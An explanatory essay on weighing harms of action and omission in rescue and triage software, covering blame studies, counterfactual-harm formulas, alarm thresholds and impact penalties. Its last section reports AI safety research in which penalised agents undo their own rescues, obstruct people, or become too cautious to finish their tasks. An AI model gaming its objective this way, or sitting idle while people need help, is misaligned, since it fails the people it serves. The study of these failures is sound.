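Designers choose a rule long before anyone is hurt, and on one view this makes them responsible for more than allowing the results. Unlike a medic who passes A in a single decision made under pressure, a programmer who writes the rule has time to think and knows that people like A will die under it repeatedly. In their work on programmed robots, described below, Chen and Xie make the related point that, to the public, writing a rule can seem to turn a tragic exception into a policy.

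Foresight makes a bad rule harder to excuse, but it doesn't turn every death under the rule into a killing. A programmer could write "never drive over a casualty" and "when medics are short, treat those who gain most" at the same time. Breaking the first rule would crush someone who might have been safe, whereas following the second leaves an untreated casualty with injuries that the system didn't cause. Since both rules were written in advance, writing them in advance can't be what separates killing from letting die.

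Someone programming a machine in advance may be able to justify some choices that a person on the scene could not. Francis and Karhu (2023), in *Getting machines to do your dirty work*, give two reasons to reject the idea that a machine should always do whatever a human ought to do in the same circumstances. First, people can know a machine's behaviour beforehand and adjust to it. For example, if attackers know that rescue robots always abandon a casualty under fire, they have a reason to fire. A programmer has to consider that effect, but by the time a robot is under fire it may be too late to influence anyone. Second, the programmer doesn't know who the victims and beneficiaries will be. Similarly, in Taurek's example of the coast guard captain, everyone agreed to a policy of saving the larger group before knowing who would be in it.

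Designers also keep some control over a system after release. Suppose a company learns that its software wrongly marks some treatable casualties as expectant, and delays correcting it. Jason Hanna discusses a similar case in which someone poisoned a teapot in the morning and can still warn the victim. They must do so even if they could have used the time to save five strangers from drowning. But they may not run over an innocent person to deliver the warning, even if five people are about to drink. Failing to undo one's own earlier act therefore seems worse than failing to help, but less bad than killing. *Letting Climate Change* argues that accounts such as Woollard's are incomplete until they explain cases of this kind. Fairly clearly, then, the company should repair its own dangerous rule before adding a feature that would help a similar number of other people.

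### How people blame robots for holding back

In 2015, Bertram Malle's team ran two online experiments on blame with 316 people in total. In the scenario, four miners are on a runaway train, and a repairman or a robot can either send it onto a side track, where it will kill one other miner, or do nothing. According to *Moral Judgments of Human vs. AI Agents in Moral Dilemmas*, people thought it more permissible for the robot to sacrifice the one miner than for the repairman to do so. They blamed the repairman considerably more for acting than for doing nothing, but blamed the robot almost equally for either.

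Three later studies found a stronger contrast. *Which robot am I thinking about?* (Malle, Scheutz and colleagues, 2016) reports that people blamed robots more for inaction than for action, but did the reverse for humans. Participants mostly pictured a mechanical robot. *Blaming the Reluctant Robot* (Komatsu, Malle and Scheutz) found similar patterns of blame in Japan and the United States. But in another experiment by Komatsu's team, neither the choice nor the kind of agent making it affected whether people called it morally wrong.

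In *The Alignment Target Problem*, Chen and Xie (2026) gave the mine-train story to 1,002 American adults. Each person judged a repairman, a robot, a robot described as programmed by company engineers, or the engineers themselves.

| Who or what people judged | Permissible to divert the train | Should divert it |
|---|---|---|
| Repairman | 71.1% | 73.1% |
| Robot | 71.1% | 78.7% |
| Robot, with its programmers mentioned | 61.8% | 68.3% |
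| Engineers programming the robot | 62.9% | 65.3% |

People's answers about the repairman and the plain robot did not differ by more than chance could explain. The share who said the engineers should program the sacrifice was 13.4 percentage points lower than the share who said the plain robot should make it (p = 0.001). It was also 7.8 points lower than the share for the repairman, but that gap is less certain (p = 0.058). Chen and Xie cite a similar result from a 2025 set of thirteen studies by Malle's team, in which people expected much the same of humans and robots but blamed humans less for doing nothing.

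It is unclear why mentioning the programmers matters. People may dislike turning the sacrifice into a standing rule, or they may object to letting a machine decide at all. When Chen and Xie used a language model to sort participants' written reasons, 12.4% of those judging the programmed robot mainly objected that robots lack moral agency, compared with 5.6% of those judging the engineers.

Designers can't use any of these experiments to decide how heavily to count an untreated casualty, because the robot could save the four miners only by killing someone. A robot that holds back in that situation is refusing to kill, whereas one that passes A to treat B kills nobody.

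The eight experiments in *Innocence over utilitarianism*, with 3,752 people, come closer to triage. A robot had to rescue either one innocent victim of an accident or the two people who had caused it. People judged the robot more favourably if it saved the innocent person, and a web survey of about 19,000 people found the same pattern. *Moral Uncanny Valley revisited* reports that people accepted either choice from a human lifeguard.

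These results suggest that it will be hard to settle the weights by asking the public. In the mine, people often wanted the robot to save the larger group, but at sea they wanted it to save the smaller group if the larger one was at fault. Triage systems normally ignore fault, with good reason, since a robot at an accident can rarely know who caused it. A rescue service that decides by counting lives should expect to be blamed for some of its correct decisions.

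### Three ways to set the weight

The simplest option is to give every lost chance of survival the same weight, whether it resulted from the system's action or its failure to act. This suits an objective that counts survivors, and Bennett would have little objection to it. A designer could instead give omissions a lower weight, in line with the view that allowing harm is easier to justify than causing it. A third option gives omissions full weight where there is a duty to help and less weight elsewhere.

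In ordinary triage, giving omissions a lower weight often doesn't change which plan ranks first. Every loss in the original three-casualty case comes from delay or neglect, so halving the weight of omissions halves all the losses, and B then C still ranks first. The weight matters when a plan also includes active harm, or when helping has drawbacks that the designer counts in full.

Suppose A has died, and debris keeps the medic from reaching B first unless a robot drags C aside, which lowers C's chance of survival by 0.20. If the robot drags C, the medic can treat B and then C. Their chances of survival are then 0.90 and 0.70, including the harm from dragging, for 1.60 expected survivors. If the robot leaves C alone, the medic treats C and then B, with chances of 0.95 and 0.60, for 1.55 expected survivors. If harm the robot causes and harm it fails to prevent count equally, the robot should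 drag C.

If omissions count half as much as active harm, leaving C alone becomes the better plan. It does B 0.30 of harm through delay, which now counts as 0.15. Dragging C does 0.20 of harm through the injury and 0.05 through delay, which count as 0.225 together because only the delay is halved. The two plans tie when omissions have 0.8 of the weight of active harm, so any discount of more than 20% reverses the decision.

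For a public rescue service, the third option gives the same answer as equal weight, since the service has a duty to both B and C. But a gain of 0.05 seems too small to justify dragging an injured person about. Woollard's argument suggests a better arrangement, in which the service counts losses from delay and neglect in full, because the robot has no body of its own to protect, and separately limits the injuries the robot may inflict. Under Quinn's defence, this protection exists to give C a say, so the robot can ask C if C is conscious.

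The third option is more useful for machines whose main job is something else. A delivery drone that flies over a casualty has no prior duty to that person, and its owner has customers waiting. Giving up one parcel to report the casualty's position is still a small sacrifice for a large benefit, and a regulator could require such reports from drones using the airspace. Landing to deliver a bandage would be a greater burden on the owner, and a designer could reasonably give less weight to a failure to land until a law or contract creates the duty.

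## Choosing the baseline for counting harm

Designers have to measure harms of omission before they can decide how heavily to count them, and the measurement depends on the baseline. Philosophers have long disagreed about which baseline to use, and since 2022 computer scientists have turned some of the options into formulas that a planner can calculate.

### Golf clubs that Robin never gets

Most of the debate starts from the counterfactual comparative account of harm. As Nathan Hanna roughly states it in *Harm* (2015), an event harms someone overall if it makes things go worse for that person than they otherwise would have gone. The account works well for ordinary injuries. If a robot breaks someone's leg, the baseline is the unbroken leg they would have had if the robot had stayed away.

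Omissions are a problem for the account. In a case from the philosopher Ben Bradley, Batman buys golf clubs for Robin, but the Joker persuades Batman to keep them. Robin would have been better off with the clubs, so the account implies that Batman harmed Robin by keeping them. Bradley finds this implausible, because "merely failing to benefit someone does not constitute harming that person". A definition that counts withholding a gift as harm seems too broad to distinguish neglecting a casualty from not doing someone a favour.

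Justin Klocksiem's *Harm, Failing to Benefit, and the Counterfactual Comparative Account* (2022) ranks the problem among the account's most serious. Klocksiem had earlier proposed a test, which Hanna describes. If someone was on course for a good outcome and an intervention prevented it, the intervention is harm. If the good outcome would have required an intervention, not intervening is only a failure to benefit. By this test, diverting an ambulance already on its way to B harms B, but never sending one may not. The test is harder to apply when software sends an ambulance to every such call, because B is then on course for help before anyone acts. Klocksiem's newer solution has also drawn objections, in a reply called *Doing Harm*.

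Hanna defends the original account. If a thief steals medicine you are bringing to someone who will die without it, the thief harms the patient, though only by preventing a benefit. Hanna argues that the Joker likewise harms Robin a little, and only by changing Batman's mind, so Batman's change of mind harms Robin too. Hanna adds that the account identifies harms without settling how strong the reasons against them are, so Batman may have harmed Robin slightly without doing anything wrong. Engineers can use this distinction, since they also need one number for the size of a harm and another for its weight.

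Another response is to always use doing nothing as the baseline. Immerman, in *The Worse Than Nothing Account of Harm and the Preemption Problem*, proposes that you harm people only if you leave them worse off than if you had done nothing. Someone who cheers up a sad friend with kind words doesn't harm the friend, even if offering a meal would have cheered the friend up more. Johansson and Risberg, in *The Worse than Nothing Account of Harm*, reply that the proposal fails when an agent does several things at once. The robot that drags C aside so that the medic can reach B raises this kind of problem. The dragging injures C, but C also gets treatment and ends up with a 0.70 chance of survival, the same as if nobody had come. The dragging therefore looks harmless if we compare C's chance of survival with what it would have been had the robot done nothing.

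Bradley eventually concluded that moral theory should avoid the idea of harm. Alastair Norcross kept the word but held that no act really harms anyone, and that the context of a conversation determines which alternative an act is compared with. *Some Acts Really Harm* disputes his view. A program has no conversational context, so its designer has to specify the comparison.

### Richens, Beard and Thompson's formula

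Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, made the comparison calculable. They replace "otherwise" with a default action, which the designer names and which serves as the baseline. They also need a causal model, a set of equations that gives each patient's outcome under every available action. Let U be the value of an outcome to the patient, here 1 for survival and 0 for death. For any action,

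expected harm = E[max(0, U under the default − U under this action)]

expected benefit = E[max(0, U under this action − U under the default)]

E is again an average, this time over all patients who might receive the action. A patient adds 1 to the harm if they die but would have lived under the default, and 1 to the benefit if they live but would have died under the default. All other patients add nothing to either count.

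Their main example is a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% and has no effect on the other 40%, half of whom recover anyway. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills the other 20%. Both treatments therefore have a survival rate of 80%. But everyone who dies after treatment 1 would have died without it, whereas half of the people killed by treatment 2 would have recovered on their own. With no treatment as the default, the figures are:

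| Action | Survival | Expected benefit | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| No treatment | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| Treatment 1 | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0 |
| Treatment 2 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.10 |

Richens and colleagues prove that an action's gain in expected utility over the default always equals its expected benefit minus its expected harm. This holds because each patient's benefit minus harm is the difference between their outcomes with the action and under the default. Both treatments gain 0.30 over no treatment, but treatment 1 has a benefit of 0.30 and no harm, while treatment 2 has a benefit of 0.40 and a harm of 0.10. An objective that counts only survivors therefore scores them equally, although Richens and colleagues say doctors systematically prefer treatment 1.

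To express that preference, they subtract a penalty:

V = U − λh

Here h is the harm, and λ is the harm aversion, the extra weight given to harms over equal benefits. At λ = 0, the system maximises U. At λ = 1, a harm counts twice as much as a benefit of the same size, because it lowers U once and the penalty subtracts it again. Treatment 1 scores 0.80 for every λ, and treatment 2 scores 0.80 − 0.10λ, so treatment 1 scores higher whenever λ is above 0.

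Harm aversion differs from ordinary caution about risk. In another of their examples, Alice has an investment with an expected return of $100 and a standard deviation of $100. Her software assistant can multiply the investment by up to 20, make a trade that adds $10 whatever happens, or cancel the investment and give her back $80. A risk-averse assistant, which penalises variation in the return, never chooses the free $10. It shrinks or cancels the investment because it treats ordinary market losses as if it had caused them. An assistant that penalises harm, with Alice's untouched investment as the default, takes the $10 when λ is above about 12 and multiplies her investment by 20 when λ is lower.

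Richens and colleagues also applied the penalty to aripiprazole, an antipsychotic drug, using a model based on trial data. At λ = 100, the best dose fell from 19.3 to 17.3 milligrams a day. They found that a dose slightly below the most effective one could cut expected harm by 90% while giving up only 2% of the effect.

Richens and colleagues prove that any objective that depends only on actions and outcomes will select a needlessly harmful action under some change in how actions lead to outcomes. An action is needlessly harmful if another is at least as good for the patient and does less harm. The proof assumes that outcomes matter to the patient and that there are at least two alternatives to the default. Penalising deaths after treatment 2 more heavily than deaths after treatment 1 would therefore not be safe everywhere, though it would spare the designer a causal model. Harm here is measured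 against the chosen default, so the result matters only to someone who accepts that default.

### A default action or a default outcome

Richens and colleagues allow the default to differ between cases. They resolve the golf clubs example by making "Robin gets no clubs" the default, since Batman owed Robin nothing. If Robin had already paid for the clubs and a shop assistant refused to hand them over, the default would be that Robin gets them, and the refusal would count as harm.

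They treat medical omissions the same way. Suppose a patient with the disease above gets no treatment and dies. A passing stranger with no duty of care did zero harm, because a stranger's default is not to treat. A doctor's default is treatment 1 if the guidelines required it. Half of untreated patients die, and treatment 1 would have cured 60% of those, so the doctor's omission has an expected harm of 0.30.

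In *Quantifying Harm*, Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022) object to using no treatment as the default, because a hospital that treated nobody would then harm nobody. They argue that this default would make leaving patients untreated preferable to treatment 2. That is true of a system that only minimises harm, but under V, leaving patients untreated scores 0.50, so it beats treatment 2 only when λ is above 3.

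*A Causal Analysis of Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022) proposes an alternative with two conditions. An action harms someone if the outcome is worse than a default level of wellbeing and the action caused it instead of a better one. The size of the harm is the gap between the actual outcome and either the default or the better outcome, whichever is lower. Batman doesn't harm Robin by not giving him golf clubs if the default is a life without new clubs. If Robin were Batman's caddy and received a set every season, the default would include the clubs.

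By the simplest test, an action causes a bad outcome only if the outcome would not have happened without it. Suppose a military drone mistakenly bombs a refugee camp just before rebels would have killed everyone in it. By that test, the drone did no harm. Beckers and colleagues use a definition called actual causation, which lets the modeller hold some facts as they actually were. The rebels did not in fact kill the refugees, and with that fact fixed, the refugees would have lived if the drone had not bombed them, so the drone caused their deaths. Richens and colleagues reach similar verdicts by leaving chosen causal paths out of the comparison, but Beckers and colleagues object that this gives the modeller too much freedom to get the desired answer.

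The accounts rank the two treatments in the same order but assign them different amounts of harm. Beckers and colleagues, taking a cure as the default outcome, calculate a harm of 0.16 for treatment 1 and 0.20 for treatment 2. The figure for treatment 2 counts everyone it kills, including those whom the disease would have killed. The figure for treatment 1 is 0.16 because 20% of its patients die, and treatment 2 would have saved 80% of them.

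Richens and colleagues think this wrongly counts treatment 1 as harmful because it is less effective on some patients, even though it never does worse than no treatment. They also offer a rescue as a counterexample. A soldier is drowning, and an officer on the bank has a duty to help. One enemy sharpshooter will shoot the soldier if the officer attempts a rescue, and another will shoot if the officer does not. The officer stays on the bank, and the soldier is shot. The soldier would also have been shot during a rescue attempt, so by their own measure the officer did no harm. Under actual causation, we can hold fixed the fact that the first sharpshooter never fired. A rescue would then have succeeded, so the officer counts as having harmed the soldier.

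Someone also has to choose the default outcome, and that choice can determine the treatment. In an example from *Quantifying Harm*, medication keeps a patient stable at half of full wellbeing, while surgery kills the patient with probability p and otherwise cures them. If the default is full health and p is below one half, minimising expected harm favours surgery. If the patient has grown used to the medication and the default is half wellbeing, medication does no harm and surgery has an expected harm of 0.5p, so a system that only minimised harm would refuse the surgery however small the risk.

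Beckers and colleagues acknowledge this dependence on the default and regard it as a way to make disagreements precise. They describe a hospital whose software reads brain scans more accurately than doctors but misses an operable tumour, and the patient dies. The family compares the death with what would have happened if a doctor had read the scan and noticed the tumour. The hospital compares it only with what could have happened under its policy of using the software, which it defends as the best policy available. Rescue services that use software to search for casualties should expect the same dispute over people the software misses but a human searcher would have found.

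### Three baselines for A, B and C

The harm counted for the medic's three casualties depends heavily on the choice of baseline. Suppose that treating someone sooner never causes a death that later treatment, or none, would have avoided. The harm to each person is then the fall in their chance of survival compared with the baseline. The last three columns of the table add up these falls.

| Plan | Expected survivors | Harm against doing nothing | Harm against treating each person first | Harm against A then B |
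|---|---|---|---|---|
| B then C | 1.80 | 0 | 0.35 | 0.30 |
| B then A | 1.70 | 0 | 0.45 | 0.20 |
| A then B | 1.60 | 0 | 0.55 | 0 |
| C then B | 1.55 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| A then C | 1.40 | 0 | 0.75 | 0.40 |
| C then A | 1.25 | 0 | 0.90 | 0.60 |

If the baseline is doing nothing, V equals the expected number of survivors, so B then C still ranks first for any λ. This baseline can count injuries that the system inflicts but not harms of omission, so a robot that never left its charging station would be recorded as causing no harm.

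Treating each person first would give three chances that add up to 2.15. B then C falls short by 0.35, of which A loses 0.30 and C loses 0.05. Nobody can do better than under this baseline, so each plan's harm is exactly 2.15 minus its expected survivors, and

V = U − λ(2.15 − U) = (1 + λ)U − 2.15λ

For any λ of zero or more, a plan with more expected survivors still scores higher, so the ranking again stays the same. The default-outcome account gives the same 0.35 if the default is survival and only the order of treatment matters, because it compares each death with the best outcome for that person under any other plan.

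The third baseline is usual practice. Suppose local medics have always treated A and then B. If the system treats B and then C instead, A's chance of survival falls by 0.30, B's rises by 0.30 and C's rises by 0.20. The benefit of 0.50 minus the harm of 0.30 equals the gain of 0.20 expected survivors, as the theorem requires. With this baseline, B then C scores 1.80 − 0.30λ, while A then B scores 1.60 whatever λ is, so the system keeps to usual practice once λ exceeds 2/3. None of the other four plans scores highest at any λ.

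Two thirds is a low threshold, since λ = 1, which counts harms double, is already enough to make the system keep the worse plan. The λ of 100 that Richens and colleagues used for aripiprazole would make the system keep almost any usual practice. Even if usual practice were C then A, the worst of the six plans, the system would keep it once λ passed about 3.7. A high λ does less damage in the drug example because the dose can be lowered gradually, whereas the medic has only six plans to choose from.

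With this baseline, the answer also depends on which plan the service already has. If the service had adopted the plan "B then C" last year, returning to "A then B" would harm B by 0.30 and C by 0.20, and the service would not be advised to return at any λ of zero or more. With λ at 1, two services with the same casualties and the same objective would each keep whichever of the two plans it already had.

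People may have relied on usual practice, and a planner's estimate of 1.80 may be less trustworthy than long experience with A then B. These are reasons to introduce a change carefully and check the estimates, but they don't show that A, who has gone first only by custom, has a stronger claim to 0.30 of a life than B and C have to 0.50. A service that only wants to limit injuries like the one from dragging C can apply λ to those alone.

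### When harm goes round in a circle

Changing the baseline at every step can cause a stranger problem. Sawant and Stensrud (2025) describe an invented set of tuberculosis treatments in *Counterfactual Harm*, a reply to the paper by Richens and colleagues with the same main title. From worst to best, the possible outcomes are death within a year, extensively drug-resistant tuberculosis, multidrug-resistant tuberculosis, latent tuberculosis, a cure with side effects, and a cure without them.

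| Treatment | Results |
|---|---|
| None | 1/6 die, 5/6 still have latent tuberculosis |
| Strong antibiotics | 1/2 develop extensively drug-resistant tuberculosis, 1/2 recover with side effects |
| Weak antibiotics | 5/6 develop multiple drug-resistant tuberculosis, 1/6 recover without side effects |

Sawant and Stensrud count a treatment as harmful to a patient if the current standard treatment would have led to a better outcome. Under their rule, doctors switch to a new treatment if it benefits at least as many patients as it harms. Compared with no treatment, strong antibiotics benefit between 1/2 and 2/3 of patients and harm the rest, so doctors switch to them. Compared with strong antibiotics, weak ones also benefit between 1/2 and 2/3 of patients and harm the rest, so doctors switch again. Although each switch benefits at least as many patients as it harms, doctors end up with a treatment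 that leaves between 2/3 and 5/6 of patients worse off than no treatment would have.

The same thing can happen with A, B and C if a service counts only how many people each change leaves worse off. Suppose it begins with C then A. Switching to A then B helps A and B and sets back only C. Switching next to B then C helps B and C and sets back only A. Switching back to C then A helps A and C and sets back only B, but it lowers the expected number of survivors by 0.55, because A's chance of survival rises by 0.10, C's rises by 0.05 and B's falls by 0.70.

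As Sawant and Stensrud acknowledge, their circle depends on counting small and large harms alike. Richens and colleagues have a good answer, because their formula measures the size of each harm. By their theorem, benefit exceeds harm exactly when expected utility rises, and expected utility can't rise at every step of a circle and end where it started. Adding a penalty doesn't change this. With λ above zero, a system that uses the current plan as its baseline will change plans only if expected utility rises by more than λ times the harm. It may keep a poor plan, but it can't return to one it has left. Keeping a single baseline throughout also prevents circles, because it gives every plan one score and so a consistent order.

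Sawant and Stensrud would stop comparing individual patients' alternative outcomes. They prefer to define a treatment as harmful if its expected utility is lower than that of the standard treatment. This also produces a consistent order, but the order depends on the numbers given to the outcomes. If the six outcomes score 0, 3, 4, 5, 9 and 10 from worst to best, strong antibiotics come first and no treatment last. If they score 0, 1, 5, 8, 9 and 10, the order reverses. Sawant and Stensrud accept that someone has to choose these numbers. Their definition also can't distinguish between the two treatments with 80% survival, which was the reason for measuring harm.

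Beckers and colleagues discuss a different circle of judgments, taken from Norcross. One death seems worse than five million headaches, and the headaches seem worse than five million people each running a one-in-a-million risk of death. Yet five million people running that risk seems worse than one death. Beckers and colleagues reply that the examples involve two different kinds of risk. People treat the risk of driving to buy headache tablets as practically zero, but they overestimate an equal risk from poison gas. A rescue planner that copied these reactions would give too little weight to the risk of a road accident and too much to the risk from an unfamiliar drone.

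### What no trial can observe

Sawant and Stensrud's other objection is harder to answer. Nobody can observe the same patient both with and without treatment, so even a randomised trial doesn't show which of the patients who died after treatment would have lived without it. A trial of the two treatments would find survival rates of 50% without treatment and 80% with either. Those figures alone are compatible with a harm anywhere between 0 and 0.20 for each treatment.

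Richens and colleagues get their exact answers from the causal model. They assume treatment 1 does nothing to the patients it fails to cure, which makes its harm zero. For treatment 2, they assume the fatal allergy is equally common in people who would have recovered on their own and people who would not. The harm would be 0.20 instead of 0.10 if only the first group had the allergy, and zero if only the second group had it.

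The medic's case also assumes that earlier treatment never hurts. Without that assumption, some of the 10% of B patients who die despite immediate treatment might have survived if treated in the second slot. Similarly, some C patients who die when treated second might have survived with no treatment. The harm of B then C, compared with A then B, could then be anything from 0.30 to 0.50, and the value of λ at which the system returns to usual practice could be anywhere from 2/3 down to 0.4. At λ = 0.5, the survival table doesn't contain enough information to choose between the two plans, although it is clear which saves more people.

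Richens and colleagues suggest calculating an upper limit on the harm when a full causal model isn't available. Using this limit is cautious about injuries, but in this example it would make the system return sooner to A then B, which favours custom over B and C.

Critics have also argued that objectives like V are incoherent and could turn a decision-maker into a "money pump", someone who pays for one exchange after another and ends up with the original item and less money. *An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility* (2026) answers them by proving that such objectives satisfy generalised versions of the standard axioms of rational choice if people's preferences cover what would have happened as well as what did. But it also cites a result by Koch and Imai, which shows that the largest class of these objectives that can be calculated from data is the additive ones,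 which depend only on the separate results of each option. A penalty for people who die but would otherwise have lived depends on both results together, so V can be coherent and still be impossible to calculate from trial data.

Some philosophers doubt that there are facts about what would have happened. Peet and Pitcovski (2022), in *Counterfactuals, Indeterminacy, and Value*, argue that if physical processes involve chance, the standard way of interpreting "would have" leaves it indeterminate whether an event was terribly harmful or highly beneficial. They think the counterfactual account of harm can avoid this only by ignoring atypical possibilities. Adam Wingårdh goes further, arguing in a paper summarised in LSE's *The real problem with counterfactual accounts of harm* (2026) that in most ordinary cases of harm, it is neither true nor false that the victim would otherwise have been better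 off.

A planner can avoid much of this difficulty by measuring harm as a fall in each casualty's chance of survival. If the medic switches from treating A then B to treating B then C, A's chance falls from 0.30 to zero. That is a loss whether or not there is any fact about what would have happened to A. The calculation needs only the survival rate under each option, which trials can provide. The measure works less well for actions that can injure or kill. If nobody can tell in advance who is allergic, Treatment 2 raises every patient's chance from 0.50 to 0.80, so by this measure it harms no one, although it kills one patient in five.

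## Keeping inaction from becoming the safe choice

A designer can accidentally build a rescue robot that hardly ever acts. A cautious alarm setting, a planner that keeps changing targets, a penalty for disturbing things, and a rule that a human must approve every step can each leave a casualty without help.

### How sure a system must be before it acts

Suppose a drone's camera picks up a warm shape that could be a person. The system estimates the probability p that it is a casualty, then either sends a responder or moves on. Let F be the cost of a false alarm and M the cost of a miss, and suppose correct decisions cost nothing. Sending a responder has an expected cost of (1 − p) × F, and moving on has an expected cost of p × M. Sending is better when

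p × M > (1 − p) × F

Adding p × F to both sides and dividing by F + M gives the rule:

act when p > F / (F + M)

If a miss and a false alarm do equal harm, the threshold for acting is 0.5. If a miss does twenty times as much harm as a false alarm, the threshold is 1/21, or about 0.048.

The difference matters most when each clue is weak. Suppose the drone finds 100 warm shapes, each with a 0.10 chance of being a person. With a threshold of 0.5, the system ignores them all, which on average is right for 90 shapes and abandons ten people. With a threshold of 0.048, it checks them all, finds the ten people and wastes 90 trips. If a wasted trip counts as 1 unit of harm and a miss as 20, ignoring the shapes causes 200 units of harm and checking them causes 90. A team that tunes its system for accuracy counts both errors equally, so it may choose to ignore the shapes without discussing how much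 weight a missed casualty should get.

Designers sometimes try to account for the harm of different errors by changing the proportion of positive examples in the training data. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* proves a formula for the right proportion in a two-way decision, but argues that the change has little effect on some standard learning methods. Setting the decision threshold directly is simpler if the probabilities are reliable.

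Telling a language model how harmful each kind of error is may not be enough to make it decide accordingly. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) found that models kept answering questions even when the penalty for errors was so high that they should mostly have abstained. The models would have scored consistently better if the best decision rule had been applied to their own stated confidence. A rescue system that uses a language model should therefore take the model's probability estimate and apply the threshold for acting in separate code.

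Using a threshold of 0.048 also means assuming that a responder is free. In the three-casualty case, suppose the medic plans to treat B then C when the drone reports a possible fourth casualty, D, whose chance of survival would rise by 0.60 with treatment. The designer counts the danger and effort of a wasted trip as a loss of 0.03 expected survivors. Based on these two figures alone, the threshold is 0.03/0.63, which is again 0.048.

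But if the medic uses the second slot to check on D, C goes untreated and loses 0.20. The total loss from a false alarm is then 0.23. A correct alarm also takes the medic away from C, so reaching D gains only 0.40 overall. The threshold becomes 0.23/(0.23 + 0.40), or about 0.37. If the medic uses the first slot instead, B has to wait and C goes untreated, for a combined loss of 0.50, and the threshold rises to about 0.84.

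The right threshold therefore depends on who else is waiting, so a number fixed at the factory will be wrong at many incidents. It also depends on the action. A second look by a drone takes no time from B or C, so the system can order one at a low probability and require a higher one before sending the medic.

### A robot that saved neither

A system can also fail by changing its decision too often. Winfield, Blum and Liu (2014), in *Towards an ethical robot*, tested a small wheeled robot in an arena with a virtual hole 60 centimetres square. Other robots, standing in for people, could not detect the hole and drove straight towards it. Every half second, the rescue robot simulated about 30 possible moves, looking ten seconds ahead, and estimated the danger of each. If its choice affected a person's safety, it took the safest move for that person, even at some risk to itself. It made a rescue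 by driving into the other robot's path, which triggered that robot's collision avoidance and turned it away from the hole.

With one person in danger, the robot succeeded every time. The researchers then sent two people towards the hole from equal distances. The robot saved one person in 16 of the 33 runs, both in three and neither in 14.

Winfield (2014), in a blog post also called *Towards an Ethical Robot*, writes that the robot clearly had time to save one of the two people. The videos showed it starting towards one person, detecting the other and turning round. Winfield (2025), in *How to make an ethical robot, and why we probably shouldn't*, explains that the robot could change its decision every half second and kept no memory of its previous choice, so it could abandon a rescue it had begun. Many of the successes were partly luck, because small differences in starting position or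 timing made one danger appear before the other.

Winfield and colleagues could have added a rule for choosing between the two people, but they thought such a rule should rest on ethical rather than engineering grounds. Leaving it out is reasonable in an experiment, but in a real rescue almost any rule would be better than none. A coin toss would give both people the same chance, and a robot that kept to the result would then have only one person to rescue, a task at which it never failed. A reader commenting on Winfield's post pointed out that Isaac Asimov had described this solution for a robot facing two equal harms in his novel *The Robots of Dawn*.

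Triage software could waver in the same way. If it ranks two casualties almost equally and updates the ranking after every pulse reading, random errors in the readings could redirect the medic several times on the way. A designer can prevent this by having the software keep its current target unless another plan is better by some margin, such as 0.05 expected survivors. Each decision to keep the target then loses at most 0.05 expected survivors, by the system's own estimates.

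Later versions of the robot did not settle the problem. In *An architecture for ethical robots*, Vanderelst and Winfield (2016) gave a humanoid robot a separate "ethical layer" that overrides its normal behaviour only when the scores of its best and worst options differ by more than 0.2. This threshold stops the layer from intervening over trivial differences. It does not determine which of two people to help when both need it, and none of the four experiments put more than one person in danger.

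Dennis, Fisher and Winfield (2015), in *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour*, rebuilt the two-person test as a simulation on a five-by-five grid, so that software could check every possible run. They proved that whenever the robot detected a person in danger and had a safe path to them, that person did not fall into the hole. Yet the second person fell in 71.9% of the time. The robot's first move, made before it could detect any danger, always took it to a far corner near its own goal. The hole then lay between the robot and the second person, so the robot had no safe path to them and broke no rule.

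A duty to help people within reach doesn't give a robot a reason to stay where it can reach them. A rescue service's objective should therefore also cover where idle drones and ambulances wait.

### Penalties that punish a rescue

In the late 2010s, researchers began designing penalties to stop software agents from causing damage that nobody had thought to forbid. A robot carrying a box across a room should avoid breaking a vase, for example, even if its designer never mentioned vases. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, describe the general form:

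score = task reward − β × (distance from the baseline)

The weight β sets how much the agent should avoid changing things. The baseline is often the state the world would be in if the agent had done nothing since the start. In that world, a casualty trapped in a flooding cellar drowns. Saving the casualty is therefore a departure from the baseline, so a penalty on every departure also penalizes the rescue.

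Suppose a robot earns 10 points for carrying someone out of the cellar and loses 1 point for each minute in which the person's condition differs from the baseline. If it carries the person out, leaves them safe and stays in operation for another 20 minutes, it scores −10. If it never enters the cellar, it scores 0. If it carries the person out and returns them to the cellar a minute later, it scores 9.

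Krakovna and colleagues produced this behaviour in simulation. A conveyor belt carried a vase towards its end, where it would break, and the agent earned a reward for taking the vase off. An agent with no penalty scored 0.98, where 1 is ideal. Several versions of the penalty, which was meant to prevent damage, led the agent to take the vase off, collect the reward and put the vase back, so the vase broke and the agent scored 0. A version that counted only irreversible losses avoided the problem, since taking a vase off a belt is reversible.

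In *Conservative Agency*, Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019) tried another solution. They penalized each action according to how much it changed the agent's ability to pursue a range of other goals, compared with doing nothing at that moment. The agent was therefore penalized for a rescue only once and had no reason to undo it.

With this baseline, doing nothing never incurs a penalty, and a large weight can make it the best option. In most of Turner and colleagues' tests, reaching the goal earned 1 point and ended the run. Ending the run also removed the agent's ability to pursue any other goal, which incurred a penalty equal to the weight. At any weight above 1, reaching the goal therefore scored less than zero, and the agent never finished its task. They suggest lowering the weight until the agent becomes effective. This is sensible for a factory robot, but a rescue team would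 need to do it in simulation, because any overly cautious setting tried in the field could leave someone to die.

A third baseline is the state of the world when the agent starts work. This suits rescue better in one way, because the casualty is alive at the start, so a death counts as a change. But it also gives the agent a reason to stop other people from changing things. In another of Krakovna's simulations, an agent with this baseline took a dish of sushi off a conveyor belt before a hungry customer could eat it. A rescue robot with the same baseline might obstruct a surgeon who needed to amputate a trapped leg.

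Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, point out that doing nothing is dangerous for a system driving a car on a motorway. They also describe environments in which small actions have large, unpredictable effects. There, a strong penalty on impact stops the agent from acting, while a weak one fails to prevent serious damage. A collapsed building is probably such an environment, because one step can shift the rubble.

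Lindner and colleagues consider it an unsolved problem to let an agent undo some of its actions but not others. A rescue robot should close a fire door it opened on the way in but should not return the casualty to the fire.

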